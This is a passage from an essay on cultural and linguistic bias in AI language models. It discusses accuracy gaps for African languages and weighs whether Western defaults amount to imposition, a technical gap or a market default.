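| Yoruba | 38 | 19 |

The gap has narrowed in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The difference between Yoruba and Spanish fell from 22 wrong answers to 10, but Yoruba speakers still got about twice as many wrong answers as Spanish speakers. The absolute difference matters more to somebody asking about a medicine. Answers in Swahili in 2025 were more accurate than answers in Spanish had been a year earlier.

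The exam was written in English for Americans and includes questions on American law and history. A model could therefore score well in Yoruba and still answer most questions about Yoruba life incorrectly.

Unlike some other languages, these have at least been tested. *Nsanku* (2026), a test of translation for 43 Ghanaian languages, reports that 42 of them had never appeared in a major multilingual comparison. According to *The African Languages Lab* (2025), researchers published 20 to 70 times as much on the leading world languages as on the leading African ones between 2020 and 2024. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that African languages had the lowest average scores on every model it examined, in tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. It suggests that a shortage of training text is partly to blame, which fits these languages' tiny shares of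 the web.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) argues that language models may widen the disparities between languages, partly because large companies' multilingual products look good enough that investment in community projects falls. A funder who hears that ChatGPT speaks Māori might well decide that Te Hiku Media no longer needs a grant.

### Imposition, technical gap or market default

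An assistant might suggest Christmas to an Indian writer because the model was trained on too little text about Indian festivals, or because the developer left it suited to the customers who pay most. The suggestion would be cultural imposition in Butt's sense only if somebody had decided what Indians ought to be offered and kept to that decision when they objected.

If AI systems favor Western values and languages because of a technical gap, more data would fix the problem. If the cause is a market default, the system will change when the user asks for something else, and the default will inconvenience people in rich countries too. For example, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Claude offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting. That setting is no more natural to someone in Leeds than to someone in Delhi. If Western values and languages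 are being imposed, the bias would persist even when the data existed and users had asked for a change.

By these tests, the Christmas suggestion was a default, since Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian. The poor results in Yoruba look mostly like a technical gap. Coloniality is a weaker charge than imposition, but it fits both cases better because colonial schooling helps explain why so many Nigerians and Indians write in English.

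Defenders of the models often suggest that users ask for another point of view, which works in many cases but not all. In the 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, telling the newer models to answer as someone from a given country brought them closer to that country's real answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could match either American or Chinese answers when given suitable prompts, while GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to the American ones. Users also can't request another point of view from autocomplete tools that don't accept instructions.

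Local developers can also train an open-weight model further, with mixed results. *Sunflower* (2025) cites work in which extra training adapted models to languages with little text. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that models adapted for African languages were worse than the originals at teaching those languages to English speakers, possibly because their extra training had included so much code and mathematics. A model that is fluent in a local language may also fail to reflect local values, a concern Agarwal and others raise in *Fluent but Foreign: Even Regional LLMs Lack Cultural Alignment* (2026).

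Another reply is that films, television and the web were Americanising people long before chatbots. They were, and *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, notes that worry about Americanisation is not new. But this precedent doesn't clear AI of the charge, since Nkrumah counted Hollywood among the instruments of neocolonialism in 1965. AI's influence also works differently, because a phrase it suggests becomes part of the user's own sentence, whereas a viewer in Accra knows that a film is American.

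The best reply is that AI systems widen access to information. A Swahili speaker who wants to understand a diagnosis can now get an explanation in her own language, where a search might once have found only English pages. She benefits even if the answer has an American slant. But as with low-paid work, the benefit doesn't show that the terms are good, and it is hard for her to bargain over a slant she can't detect.

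Developers probably come closest to imposing values when they train models to be harmless, because that training involves choosing between values. A company that trains its model to condemn corporal punishment takes a side on something people in many countries still dispute. But it would be odd to call every such choice colonial. A model that copied each country's average opinion would impose the majority's view on everyone else, including a gay man in Kampala who asks it for advice. The local norm may also have a colonial history, since British rulers brought laws against homosexual acts to Uganda and India.
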